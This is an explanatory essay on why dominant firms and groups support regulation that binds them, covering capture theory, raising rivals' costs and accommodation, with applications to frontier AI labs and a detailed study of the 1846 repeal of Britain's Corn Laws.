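# When incumbents back regulation that binds themselves, with lessons for frontier AI labs

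## Why a company might support a rule that binds it

Businesses usually lobby against laws that restrict them, but dominant groups have sometimes backed such laws and occasionally helped to draft them. In 1846 a British Parliament full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept up the price of home-grown grain. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he supported wide-reaching regulation of AI, including licences. Some observers take such requests at face value, while others look for a hidden advantage. *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation*, a newsletter column in The Dispatch, treats Altman's request with suspicion, on the grounds that incumbents have long demanded regulation.

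An incumbent is a firm or group that already dominates a market or political system. A binding rule is enforced by penalties or exclusion, so a firm cannot drop it at will as it can a voluntary pledge. A firm's narrow interest is its expected profit, and a group's is its members' expected income, regardless of what their leaders believe about the public good.

Whether a rule runs against that interest depends on what would happen without it. A careless competitor might take the firm's customers, or a legislature might pass a worse rule a year later. The true cost of a rule is how much worse off the firm is with it than without it, so the cost can be negative even when compliance is expensive. Explanations of why firms support binding rules fall into six groups, and a single company can fit several at once.

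### Costs that fall harder on rivals

The suspicious view owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry with enough votes or money can turn those powers to its own use. Cash subsidies attract newcomers who then share the money, so Stigler expected politically strong industries to seek control over entry instead. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since it was created in 1938.

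The usual name for the result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it should control, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. His claim is too strong as a general law. He acknowledged onerous rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but called them exceptions. Fifty years later, a critic in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, cited his most famous sentence as the prime case of overclaiming. Stigler also observed that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, so a large company that invites regulation cannot count on getting the terms it wants. When the federal government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their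 daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

Capture describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it regulates. The corresponding motive for a firm is raising rivals' costs, or backing a rule because it costs competitors more than it costs the firm. If a rule costs the market leader $5 million but shifts $10 million of profit to it from a rival, the leader comes out $5 million ahead. If the rule shifted only $4 million, the leader would lose $1 million and would not have this motive to support it.

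*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a firm can profit by making its competitors' costs higher. In the paper's model, a dominant firm faces many small competitors. Raising the small firms' costs makes them sell less at a given price, which leaves more customers for the dominant firm. That firm profits if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Salop and Scheffman compared this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss in the hope that a rival will leave the market. Raising a rival's costs brings in money at once, even if the rival stays. They noted that a mandatory product standard could shut out competitors while costing the dominant firm next to nothing. They also found that a cost increase that hits every firm equally can still raise profits across an industry, provided that newcomers cannot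 easily enter, customers have few alternatives, and the cost of producing one more unit rises faster than the average cost.

Compliance costs often fall harder on small firms even when nobody intended them to. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, accepts that the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration may do good on balance, but he also points out that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can (Conversable Economist, 2022). AI developers may also have a motive to support rules that disadvantage their rivals. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) argues that the companies that reach the market first can lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach, and so hold off later entrants with a better one.

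Firms that profit from a rule seldom campaign for it alone. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described their alliance with people who support the rule on moral grounds. He had gone to Washington to review proposed federal regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them. The title refers to American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close.

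In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers support a regulation more for its details than for its principle. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday liquor sales, but not on Sunday drinking. One of his cases is the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which restricted logging on 320,000 acres in the early 1990s to comply with rules that protected the northern spotted owl. The same protections put more than five million acres of federal forest out of loggers' reach. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser gained from the rules despite its own restrictions, with profit in one quarter up 81 percent from a year earlier.

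Yandle picked cases that fit his theory, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. The political scientist Amanda Kennard looked for it across thousands of firms in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020). She began with a model of two companies that sell the same product. A climate rule raises both companies' unit costs, but less for the one with more "green capital". Kennard uses this term for anything that makes adjustment cheaper, such as a newer plant or a contract for hydroelectric power. In the model, a rise in a firm's own unit cost hurts it twice as much as an equal rise in its rival's cost helps it, so a firm gains from the rule only if it has more than twice its rival's green capital.

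The leader gains from the rule only if its cost advantage is large enough. In a market where the price starts at 10 and falls by 1 with each unit sold, each firm earns 11.1 without the rule. If the rule adds 1 to the leader's unit cost and 3 to the rival's, the leader's profit rises to 13.4 and the rival's drops to 2.8. If it adds 2 and 3, the leader's profit falls to 9. Foreign competition increases the advantage the leader needs, because importers escape the rule. With two importers in the same market, the leader would need at least four times its domestic rival's green capital to gain.

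Kennard then studied the cap-and-trade bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. Her data covered 8,216 listed US firms in 276 industries. She counted a firm as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated its competitors' costs by measuring how many of them were in places that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves. A firm one standard deviation above the average on either measure was about 70 percent more likely than the base rate to lobby for the bill. The firm's own location had a small and statistically insignificant effect. These companies seem to have backed the bill because of their costs relative to competitors.

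The finding is a correlation, and gaps in the data cut the two regressions to 2,722 and 531 observations. Individual cases support it. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which ran nearly 70 percent of its smelting on long-term hydroelectric contracts, campaigned for the bill. Its competitor Noranda, whose one smelter drew on a mostly coal-fired utility, threatened to move to Mexico. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy standard in 2004. It then discovered that the standard hurt its competitors' older gas plants far more than it hurt Xcel, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

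Kennard also derived that as a policymaker becomes less inclined to regulate, the firms that would gain from a rule stop spending on it, while the firms that would lose keep lobbying. Corporate support should thus appear mainly when a rule already has a real chance of passing. That makes a company's motive hard to identify, because the same prospect can also frighten it into backing a rule it dislikes.

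### The lesser evil and the common restraint

Accommodation means backing a mild rule because a harsher one is likely without it. Suppose a company can accept a rule that costs it 30, or resist and face a 40 percent chance of one that costs it 100. Resisting has an expected cost of 40, so the company does better to accept the mild rule. It would still prefer no rule, and it would oppose both if the chance of the harsh one fell below 30 percent.

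The bargain works only if the mild rule shuts out the harsh one. Suppose that after the mild rule passes, there is still a 20 percent chance that the harsh rule replaces it. The expected cost is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100, or 44, and the company should have gambled. A company that supports a mild rule to avoid a harsh one will therefore care a great deal about provisions that block further regulation. In the United States the strongest of these is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

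A company may also support a rule that binds it when customers, insurers and politicians do not distinguish between the firms in its industry. One firm's accident then damages them all, which is known as shared reputation. Suppose two AI labs must each decide whether to test their systems carefully before release. A lab that skips the tests saves money and launches first. It also makes an accident more likely, but the other lab would bear part of the harm.

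| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 10 |
| **Lab A skips** | A earns 10, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

Lab A earns 2 more by skipping the tests, whatever lab B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore skip, and each earns 5 instead of the 8 it would earn if both tested. A promise to test does not help, because each lab still gains by breaking it. A rule with a fine above 2 makes testing the better choice if the regulator catches every offender; if it catches only half of them, the fine must exceed 4. Each lab would vote for such a rule, but only if it covered both, since a lab that had to test while its competitor did not would earn 3, less than the 5 it earns when both skip.

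Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found a similar effect in a more detailed model, though their players are partners in a supply chain, unlike the two labs above. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system and invests in its performance and safety. A specialist, such as a firm that adapts the system for hospitals, then adds to both and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

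In the simplest case that Laufer and colleagues model, the developer and the specialist have the same costs and each receive half of the revenue. Without a rule, each contributes 0.25 to safety, and the product reaches the market with a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist alone to ensure a level of at least 0.45, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must then bring the product up to 0.45 by itself. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45, even though the product already exceeded the required level. The developer's payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.41, and the specialist's drops to 0.21. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They proved that some such floor exists in every version of the model with quadratic costs in which both players would invest in safety and performance without regulation. A developer in this position has a selfish reason to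 welcome weak rules on the companies that use its product.

Floors on both players can do the opposite. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each player's payoff rises to about 0.44. They could not have reached this outcome by agreement, because the specialist moves last and would do better to cut back. The developer, expecting this, would not make the extra investment. The rule works as a commitment device, making the extra investment worthwhile for each player by binding the other. The model has one developer, one specialist and no competitors, so it shows that a binding rule can benefit both players, but not how often this happens in real markets.

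### Beliefs, investments and elections

The remaining explanations come from the long argument over why British landowners gave up the tariffs that protected them. In the ideas explanation, incumbents accept a rule because they believe it is right or fits their principles. This is the only explanation in which a company knowingly accepts less profit than it would make without the rule, even after counting everything that would happen without it. It is also the hardest to establish, because a company with any of the other motives has good reason to claim this one.

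The portfolio explanation is that incumbents accept a rule because they, or those they answer to, now own assets that it does not hurt. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) gives a modern version, describing climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that speed up climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. As the value of these assets changes, political positions can change too. An oil company that has bought heavily into wind power may come to favour a carbon tax without changing its views on the climate. This differs from raising rivals' costs because the company can gain even if no competitor loses.

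The electoral-threat explanation is that incumbents accept a rule because voters or reformers may otherwise take more from them. It resembles accommodation, in which a company accepts a rule for fear of a stricter version, but an incumbent under electoral threat may fear losing its seats in Parliament or the political system that protects its property. Such a concession can fail to achieve its purpose. Germany passed the world's first national social insurance laws in the 1880s, partly to draw workers away from socialism. Some twenty years later Henry Axel Bueck, the head of the country's most powerful association of industrialists, remarked that the laws had not done so.

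### Sincere or strategic support

Bueck's remark opens *Yes, and Comparative Analysis Too*, Peter Swenson's 2005 rejoinder in a dispute about American employers and the welfare state. Some prominent businessmen supported the Social Security Act of 1935, which created federal old-age pensions and unemployment insurance, and many more came to accept it afterwards. Swenson thought much of this support reflected real business interests. Large employers who already paid good wages and benefits stood to gain if the law forced low-paying competitors to bear similar costs. The politicians who designed the programmes also expected business to support them eventually.

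Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, replied that such support may only show what employers thought they could get. They distinguish genuine preferences from "induced" or "strategic" ones, which reflect accommodation to circumstances. Suppose employers would like no pension law best, then a small state scheme, then a modest federal scheme, and a generous federal scheme least. Once Congress is considering only the last two, employers will campaign for the modest federal scheme, and a historian who reads their letters to Congress will record them as its supporters. If it passes, they will have won the vote but got only their third choice, because the two cheaper options had already dropped off the agenda.

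The best evidence for this reading comes from the years before the Depression, when employers had less to fear. The states then controlled social policy, and a state that burdened its firms risked losing them to its neighbours. Employers therefore got roughly what they wanted, and the laws that passed are some evidence of their real preferences. They wanted workmen's compensation, which replaced unpredictable lawsuits over injuries with fixed payments. In a 1910 survey by the National Association of Manufacturers, 95 percent of employers favoured automatic compensation for industrial accidents. They did not want pensions, and by 1929 only six states had old-age pension laws, which reached about 1,000 people nationwide. The Depression moved the decision to Washington, where threatening to move to another state carried little weight, and business opinion on pensions softened after that.

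On pensions, then, Hacker and Pierson make the stronger case about employers as a group. Their evidence is weaker against the claim that particular firms with generous benefits of their own gained from burdening other firms. Such firms could have sincerely wanted a federal law while most other employers were adapting to one they had failed to prevent. In *Bringing Power Back In* (2015), a review of this literature, Paster found that since the 1990s researchers had turned their attention to what business wants and neglected how much power it has.

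Hacker and Pierson are especially wary of support that appears after a law has passed. Employers may have concluded that repeal is hopeless, softened the law during its implementation, or changed their minds. The mix of firms can also change, as companies that the law hurt shrink or close and companies that it favoured grow. Only some of these explanations imply that business wanted the law in the first place.

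### Five checks on a company's motives

Five checks follow from this dispute and the work on rivals' costs, and they apply equally to grain tariffs and AI laws.

A company that met a standard before anyone proposed requiring it can comply at little cost, and it gains if rivals must catch up. Early compliance is therefore consistent with wanting to raise rivals' costs, but also with sincere belief, since people who think a practice is right tend to adopt it before they have to. Investment that began years before any bill is better evidence of belief, or of a shifting portfolio, than a policy announced in the week of a hearing.

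Raising rivals' costs can explain a company's support for a rule only if the rule raises an identifiable rival's costs by more than the company's own, and in Kennard's model by more than twice as much. If the rule falls equally on every firm, concern for a shared reputation becomes a more plausible explanation. Laufer and colleagues give a reason to check the effects on suppliers and customers too, since a firm may welcome a rule that burdens its customers.

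*What terms it fought for.* Yandle's point about details implies that a company's drafts and amendments are better evidence of its motives than its speeches. A company may endorse a principle and then spend its lobbying budget on thresholds, exemptions and the choice of regulator. Support that depends on preemption suggests accommodation. A company that insists the rule cover every competitor may be protecting a shared reputation or raising rivals' costs, so this check rarely identifies the motive without the previous one.

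A company that would prefer no rule can come to support a mild one because it fears a worse outcome from a bill in another chamber, a pending lawsuit, an election or a stricter law abroad. The useful evidence is what the company asked for before the threat arose, and whether it still supported the rule once the threat had gone.

A company that campaigned for a law and then, once it is enacted, works to weaken it in court or through the regulator was probably accommodating a law it expected to pass anyway. One that presses for stricter enforcement either believes in the rule or profits from its effect on others. Quiet compliance is the hardest to interpret, because a company that has rebuilt its plant to meet a rule then has a reason to want the rule kept, whatever it wanted before.

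## The Corn Laws and the landowners who voted to repeal them

In nineteenth-century Britain, "corn" meant grain of all kinds, especially wheat. The Corn Laws kept grain prices high, which allowed farmers to pay higher rents. The landowners who lived on those rents could have blocked repeal in either house of Parliament by voting together.

### A tariff that moved with the price

Parliament had regulated grain imports since the seventeenth century, but the law people fought over dated from 1815, at the end of the Napoleonic Wars. It barred foreign wheat from sale in Britain until the home price reached 80 shillings a quarter (eight bushels, or roughly 220 kilograms), after which the wheat came in duty-free. The encyclopedia entry *Corn Laws, Repeal of* describes a law that satisfied neither landlords and farmers, who never got the high prices they expected, nor consumers, who saw no benefit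 from cheap grain abroad.

In 1828 Parliament replaced the ban with a sliding scale that lowered the duty as the home price rose. The duty was 34 shillings and 8 pence when the price was 52 shillings a quarter, 20 shillings and 8 pence at 66 shillings, and 1 shilling at 73 shillings. Officials set the duty by averaging prices in 148 towns, as Weatherup explains in *Critical Juncture Theory and the Repeal of the British Corn Laws*. Merchants paid the duty when they released grain for sale, not when the ship arrived.

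This gave merchants a strong reason to wait for higher prices. A merchant who sold at 66 shillings kept 45 shillings and 4 pence after duty. If he stored the wheat until the price reached 73 shillings, he kept 72 shillings, so a 7-shilling price rise earned him nearly 27 shillings more. Wheat therefore stayed off the market just as bread was getting more expensive. In years of good harvests, the scale worked almost like the old ban. Weatherup puts total wheat imports for 1834 to 1836 at 2,428 quarters, compared with 166,128 in 1832 alone.

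Sir Robert Peel, who became Conservative prime minister in 1841, cut the top duty to 20 shillings in 1842. Because the duty kept changing, economic historians disagree about how much protection the laws gave. *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (Irwin and Chepeliev 2020) collects their estimates. Werner Schlote, using the duty schedule and annual prices, put the average tariff at 51 percent for 1828 to 1841 and 36 percent for 1842 to 1845. Jeffrey Williamson compared British and foreign prices and got 54 percent for the 1830s. He estimated that Peel's 1842 reform removed 32 percentage points and repeal removed the remaining 22. By his figures, the Conservatives gave up more protection in 1842, when their party stayed together, than in 1846.

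The lowest estimate comes from Paul Sharp, who divided the revenue from the duties by the value of the grain imported and got an average of 28 percent. He thought Schlote's method overstated the tariff because merchants released so much grain when prices were high and duties low. In *1846 and All That*, Sharp concluded that statutory protection was significant for only a few years after 1815. The published version adds that the 1828 scale was meant to let grain in at low duties, with prohibitive duties as the exception.

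### What repeal cost the landowners

Irwin and Chepeliev started from Sharp's 28 percent and estimated the effects of removing it. They used a general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which prices, wages, rents and output adjust together until supply matches demand in every market. Their data came from a table of the British economy in 1841, divided into 18 sectors and income from land, labour and capital. They ran the model twice, assuming that traders and landowners responded more strongly to price changes in one run than in the other.

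| Effect of removing a 28 percent grain tariff | Weaker responses | Stronger responses |
|---|---|---|
| Return to land | −3.1% | −3.9% |
| Real wages | +0.8% | +1.0% |
| Return to capital | +1.0% | +1.3% |
| Grain grown in Britain | −9.8% | −12.0% |
| Grain imports | +58.3% | +76.0% |
| Welfare of the richest tenth | −1.4% | −1.4% |
| Welfare of everyone else | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Welfare of the whole country | −0.3% | −0.1% |

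Repeal transferred income from rich to poor. Irwin and Chepeliev assigned 89 percent of land rents to the richest tenth of earners, while the other nine-tenths lived mainly on wages and spent most of their income on food. Britain as a whole lost slightly because it was such a large trader. Buying more foreign grain raised the price of that grain, and selling more textiles to pay for it lowered the price of textiles. Irwin and Chepeliev reported the same pattern in the 2021 journal version.

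These effects are small for a law that brought down a government. In the model, the average price of home-grown and imported grain falls by only 4 to 5 percent, because foreign growers charge more as British demand rises, buyers do not treat foreign wheat as a perfect substitute for British wheat, and imports made up only 10 to 15 percent of consumption. Other historians estimate that the Corn Laws had a much larger effect on wheat prices, of 17 to 33 percent over the first half of the century.

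Estimates of the loss to landowners depend mainly on whether they could turn wheat fields into pasture. Irwin and Chepeliev assumed that they could convert some of the land. Williamson assumed that they could not, and found that agricultural rents fell by about 12 percent and rents on grain land by 41 percent. Kevin O'Rourke, on a similar assumption, got 9 and 38 percent. Williamson's and O'Rourke's estimates probably fit better for an estate with heavy soil that grew almost nothing but wheat, while an estate with good grazing might have lost very little.

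Events fit the milder estimates better. Wheat output fell by 13 percent between 1845 and 1849, compared with about 11 percent in the model. Farm rents were about 6 percent higher in 1850 than in 1840, before adjusting for inflation. That is weak evidence about the effect of repeal, though, because the decade included a famine and a commercial crisis, and wheat prices rose by 37 percent between 1845 and 1847 before falling.

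Landowners voted on what they expected, and many expected much worse. One duke told the Lords that the bill would get rid of 600,000 small farmers in England and nearly as many in Ireland. He said that the families of some of his own tenants had held their farms under his family for 350 and 450 years. On any of these estimates, repeal was against the narrow interest of a landowner who lived on rents from wheat.

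### The votes of 1846

The Commons had rejected free trade in grain by large majorities for twenty years. Schonhardt-Bailey's *Specific factors, capital markets, portfolio diversification and free trade* (1991) lists the main divisions, or recorded votes. The figures for the second reading come from The Spectator's *The New Corn Bill Division*.

| Date | Question | For freer trade | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
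| April 1826 | Consider free trade in corn | 81 | 250 |
| March 1834 | Set up a committee on the Corn Laws | 155 | 312 |
| February 1842 | Abolish all duties on corn | 90 | 393 |
| 27 February 1846 | Take up Peel's plan for repeal | 337 | 240 |
| 6 March 1846 | Repeal at once instead of in 1849 | 78 | 265 |
| 27 March 1846 | Second reading of Peel's bill | 302 | 214 |
| 15 May 1846 | Third reading of Peel's bill | 327 | 229 |

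As late as 1844, Conservative MPs voted 308 to 1 against a motion for repeal. In December 1845, with the potato crop failing in Ireland and the Anti-Corn Law League campaigning across the country, Peel put repeal to his cabinet, resigned and returned to office. He announced the plan to the Commons on 27 January 1846. Lower duties would apply for three years and then end in 1849, which is why the members who wanted immediate repeal lost heavily on 6 March.

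According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 329 MPs supported the bill on its third reading and 231 opposed it, including the tellers, the members who count the votes. Liberals voted 223 to 9 in favour and Conservatives 222 to 106 against, so Peel passed his bill with the votes of the opposition and just under a third of the Conservatives who voted.

Conservative MPs split over repeal according to the kind of seat they held. English counties were mostly rural, and boroughs were towns, some of them very small.

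| Conservatives voting on the third reading | For repeal | Against |
|---|---|---|
| English counties | 12 | 103 |
| English boroughs | 68 | 78 |
| All other seats | 26 | 41 |

One in ten of the Conservatives from English counties voted for repeal, but nearly half of those from English boroughs did.

Landowners could have defeated the bill. The historian William Aydelotte, who assembled data on the MPs of 1841 to 1847, estimated that the landowning aristocracy and gentry made up about 80 percent of Parliament. That leaves around 130 of the 658 members of the Commons outside the landed class. Even if all of them had voted for repeal, the bill would have needed nearly 200 landowners to reach 329 votes. Many landowning MPs were Liberals who had backed lower duties for years, so the Conservatives who changed sides in 1846 are harder to explain.

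The House of Lords was a more extreme case, since the landed aristocracy dominated it and did not answer to voters. It gave the bill a second reading on 28 May by 211 to 164. Proxies, votes cast for absent peers, supplied 35 of the 47-vote margin. Hansard's *Corn Importation Bill Adjourned Debate* gives 138 to 126 among the peers in the chamber and 73 to 38 among the proxies. The Duke of Wellington, who closed the debate for the government, warned that the Lords would be powerless if they stood alone against the Crown and the Commons, and that the next government would only bring the same bill back. He did not argue that repeal would be good for the peers' estates. His argument was a form of accommodation, although the danger he described was the loss of the House's standing rather than a harsher tariff law.

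Ninety-three peers signed a formal protest against the third reading of the Corn Bill. Lord Radnor complained, in Hansard's *The Protest Against the Corn Importation*, that no more than a third of the signers had been present when the House voted. On the Thursday in June when the bill passed its last stage in the Lords, the Commons defeated Peel's bill on public order in Ireland by 292 to 219. Some protectionists joined the opposition to bring him down, and The Spectator's *News of the Week* called the Irish bill a pretext for punishing him over corn. He left office soon afterwards.

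### Sweeteners for the losers

In his statement of 27 January, Peel asked manufacturers as well as landowners to give up protection. He called on manufacturers to go first, since Parliament had already removed the duties on their raw wool and cotton. He proposed to end the 10 percent duty on plain cotton cloth and halve the 20 percent duty on made-up cotton goods, with similar cuts for wool and linen. Landowners who thought of protection as a bargain between industries could see that manufacturers were also giving something up, although British cotton mills had little to fear from imports.

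The bill's supporters also pointed to measures that would ease the change for agriculture. Parliament offered landowners in Great Britain public loans totalling up to £2 million, repayable over 22 years, to drain wet farmland. Drained land grew more grain at a lower cost, so it could stay profitable at a lower price. Schonhardt-Bailey describes the loans as the clearest case of the government enticing farmers who had no other investments to accept repeal. In Hansard's *Total and Immediate Repeal of the Corn Laws*, one MP said he trusted that nobody would regard the accompanying measures as compensation.

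He had a point about the size of the offer. National income in 1841 was about £450 million, and landowners received roughly a tenth of it. If repeal cut their income by 3 to 4 percent, as Irwin and Chepeliev estimate, it cost them between £1.4 million and £1.8 million a year. The drainage fund was worth little more than one year's loss, and they had to pay it back. The fund also did not save the weakest farms, and small grain farmers with little capital emigrated to the United States in unprecedented numbers in the early 1850s.

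### Railway shares and the new investors

According to the portfolio explanation, many landowners may no longer have had so much to lose from repeal. The usual economic account, which Schonhardt-Bailey set out to correct, relies on the specific factors model. In this model, land can only produce crops and a cotton mill can only produce cotton, so the owner of each wants protection for his own industry and free trade in everything else. Aydelotte's figure shows that industrialists did not take over Parliament after the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more of the middle class, although textbooks applying the model to Britain assumed that they had.

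Schonhardt-Bailey kept the model but changed its assumption that each person owns only one thing. A landowner cannot turn a field into a factory, but he can use the rent to buy shares in one. He still loses when the price of grain falls, but he may gain from whatever helps industry. As landowners diversified, she argued, some came to want the same things as industrialists and others became nearly indifferent. Tenant farmers and landowners close to insolvency could not diversify, and remained staunch protectionists.

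British landowners had invested outside farming long before 1846. The historian Lawrence Stone found that 63 percent of the 158 noble families he studied for the years 1560 to 1639 had put money into trading, colonial or industrial ventures. Those investments had not turned their descendants into free traders, so diversification can explain their votes for repeal only if something later changed. Schonhardt-Bailey argues that the change was the railway boom that began in the mid-1830s, which raised exports of coal and iron and created a national market in shares.

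Landowners had always earned royalties from coal under their estates, and some of the gentry drew half their income from minerals. Between 1830 and 1850 British coal output rose from 15 million to 49 million tons a year, largely because of the railways. Buying shares also became much easier after 1825, when Parliament repealed the Bubble Act, which had made it illegal to deal in the shares of companies without a charter. Investors rushed to buy shares after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. The Direct Western Railway received 1.4 million applications for 120,000 shares. Parliament authorised £17.8 million of railway capital in 1844 and £136 million in 1846.

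Landowners invested in the railway boom. By a conservative estimate, they made up 18 percent of subscribers to the railway companies floated in 1844 and 1845, and another estimate gives 28 percent for 1820 to 1844. Companies often reserved shares for landowners, who were less likely to oppose a line across their property if they held shares. The companies also paid landowners on average twice the market price for land, because a legal fight over its value would have cost even more.

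Schonhardt-Bailey claims only that diversified landowners had spread their risks over several industries, and so had less reason to fight for one of them. Diversification did not automatically make a landowner a free trader. She concedes that some railways existed to carry farm produce to British towns, and that much of the new coal and iron went into building railways at home. A landowner with shares in a line that carried wheat to London had two reasons to want British wheat to sell well.

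### Whose investments mattered

The simplest version of the portfolio explanation is that MPs voted in their own financial interest. A majority of MPs in the 1840s held railway shares, and one in seven was a railway director. One historian blamed these railway interests for the failure of the government's attempts to regulate the railways.

Schonhardt-Bailey tested whether the same kind of self-interest explained repeal and concluded that it did not. After 1832 the landed interest in Parliament declined and business interests grew, but slowly, and business did not overtake land until the 1870s. McKeown (1989), in *The Politics of Corn Law Repeal and Theories of Commercial Policy*, found that MPs' votes were systematically related to both their own interests and those of their constituents. He doubted that the MPs' own diversification could have been decisive. Even if many of them had business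 holdings that historians have missed, those holdings would have to be very large to have decided the outcome.

McKeown also suggested that government jobs may have influenced MPs' votes more than their shareholdings did. Aydelotte had noticed that Conservative office-holders supported Peel heavily, and the government still controlled a great deal of patronage, which was worth money to an MP and his relatives. This evidence is inconclusive because office-holders also had more business interests than other Conservatives and sat for places that grew less grain.

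Schonhardt-Bailey therefore looked at what constituents owned. If voters had moved money from land into industry, an MP would lose less support by voting for free trade. She measured voters' holdings from two sets of tax records.

The first was the register of death duties, taxes on what people left when they died. She drew a random sample of 1 percent of the entries for two years, 162 people for 1830 and 184 for 1850. The proportion who owned stock rose from 3.7 percent (six people) to 12.5 percent (23 people), and the number of counties with stockholders rose from four to thirteen. The sample covered anyone whose estate appeared in the register, so the new stockholders may not have been landowners. It is good evidence that share ownership spread, but much weaker evidence that landowners were buying the shares.

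She scored each estate by subtracting the fraction held in land from the fraction held in stocks and shares. Scores run from −1 for an estate that was all land to +1 for one that was all shares. Suppose a man left £1,000, with £200 in shares, £600 in land and £200 in cash and government bonds. His score would be 0.2 minus 0.6, or −0.4. If he had sold £200 of the land to buy shares, his score would have been zero. Land was not subject to death duty, so she estimated it from the charges on real estate and the residue of the estate, which included some property that was not farmland. She then averaged the scores in each county.

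Her second source was the income tax returns for 1814 and 1856, which recorded income by constituency. A county's score was the share of its taxed income from trade, manufacturing and the professions, minus the share from owning rural land. For boroughs, she also counted income from urban property as industrial.

She compared these scores with the votes using probit, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. She allowed for the MP's party, whether the local economy of 1831 and 1832 favoured free trade, and the effect of the 1832 reform on the seat. The table gives her results for the first and last of the 1846 votes. A positive coefficient means that MPs from seats with higher scores were more likely to support repeal. The figure in brackets is the t-ratio, which compares the coefficient with its margin of error. By convention, a value of about 2 or more is treated as unlikely to be due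 to chance.

| Records and vote | Score, all seats | Change in score, counties | Change in score, boroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death duties, February | 0.67 (2.25) | −0.13 (−0.28) | 0.39 (1.36) |
| Death duties, May | 0.56 (1.88) | −0.74 (−1.36) | 0.48 (1.65) |
| Income tax, February | 1.24 (3.60) | 1.78 (1.10) | −4.20 (−1.53) |
| Income tax, May | 1.06 (3.16) | 0.51 (0.30) | −1.45 (−0.57) |

The results for all seats support her. In both sets of records, MPs from more diversified places were more likely to vote for repeal, and the income tax results are strong. An MP who otherwise had an even chance of supporting the third reading would have had about a 70 percent chance if his seat's income tax score had been half a point higher. The link was weaker in the 1834 vote, as we would expect if diversification was still growing.

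The results for change bear more directly on the theory but are much less helpful. If landowners moved their money and their MPs followed, the seats that changed most should have moved furthest towards free trade. The death duty records roughly show this for boroughs but not counties, while the income tax records show it for counties but not boroughs. Only one of the eight coefficients is significant even at the 90 percent level. Schonhardt-Bailey suggests that borough MPs responded to the spread of share ownership and county MPs only to the wider growth of trade and manufacturing. She also points out that most boroughs were already industrial in 1814, so a high score could go with a small change. She calls this interpretation speculative.

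### How far the portfolio explanation goes

The scores she used to explain the votes of 1846 come from later records, the death duty records of 1850 and the income tax records of 1856. Britain had no income tax between 1815 and 1842, and 1856 was the first year with complete figures for every county and borough. By then repeal had been law for a decade and may itself have shifted income from land to industry, so some of the link between scores and votes could reflect repeal's effect on the scores. This is less of a problem for the death duty records, since people who died in 1850 had probably made most of their investments some years before. But those records cover only 184 estates, an average of three or four for each of the fifty or so counties of England and Wales.

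A second problem is that the income tax returns do not show who owned what. Schonhardt-Bailey acknowledges that a county's score rises as much when a manufacturer builds a mill there as when its landowners buy railway shares. If manufacturers caused the rise, land and industry remained opposed and industry grew stronger, which is the conventional explanation she wanted to replace. The split between county and borough Conservatives fits either one. Her case that landowners diversified depends on the two sets of records agreeing, and they agree about the scores but not about how the scores changed.

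Irwin and Chepeliev's figures offer another check on the theory. In their model, repeal lowers the return to land by about three times the percentage by which it raises the return to capital. A landowner with equal incomes from rents and shares would therefore have lost a little over 1 percent of his income, compared with 3 or 4 percent for one who lived on rents alone. To break even, he would have needed about £3 of income from capital for every £1 of rent. Few country gentlemen can have had that much, so for most diversified landowners railway shares reduced the loss from repeal to a small one but did not eliminate it.

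That fits Schonhardt-Bailey's milder claim that landowners became less determined to defend the Corn Laws, though she never said that diversification produced repeal by itself. It also helps explain why those who had only farms resisted most. The duke who spoke up for his tenants reminded the Lords that farmers in South Nottinghamshire had recently elected a protectionist, at no expense to him, in place of a cabinet minister.

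The timing is harder to explain by shifts in investment, which took decades. Conservative MPs voted 308 to 1 against repeal in 1844, yet 106 voted for it two years later. In *From the Corn Laws to Free Trade* (2006), Schonhardt-Bailey found that the Conservatives who followed Peel had represented more diversified districts than the rest of the party. Boyer (2007) notes in a review of the book that these MPs had kept voting for protection, to some degree against their constituents' interests, until Peel changed his mind.

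## Ideas, fear of reform and Peel's choice in 1846

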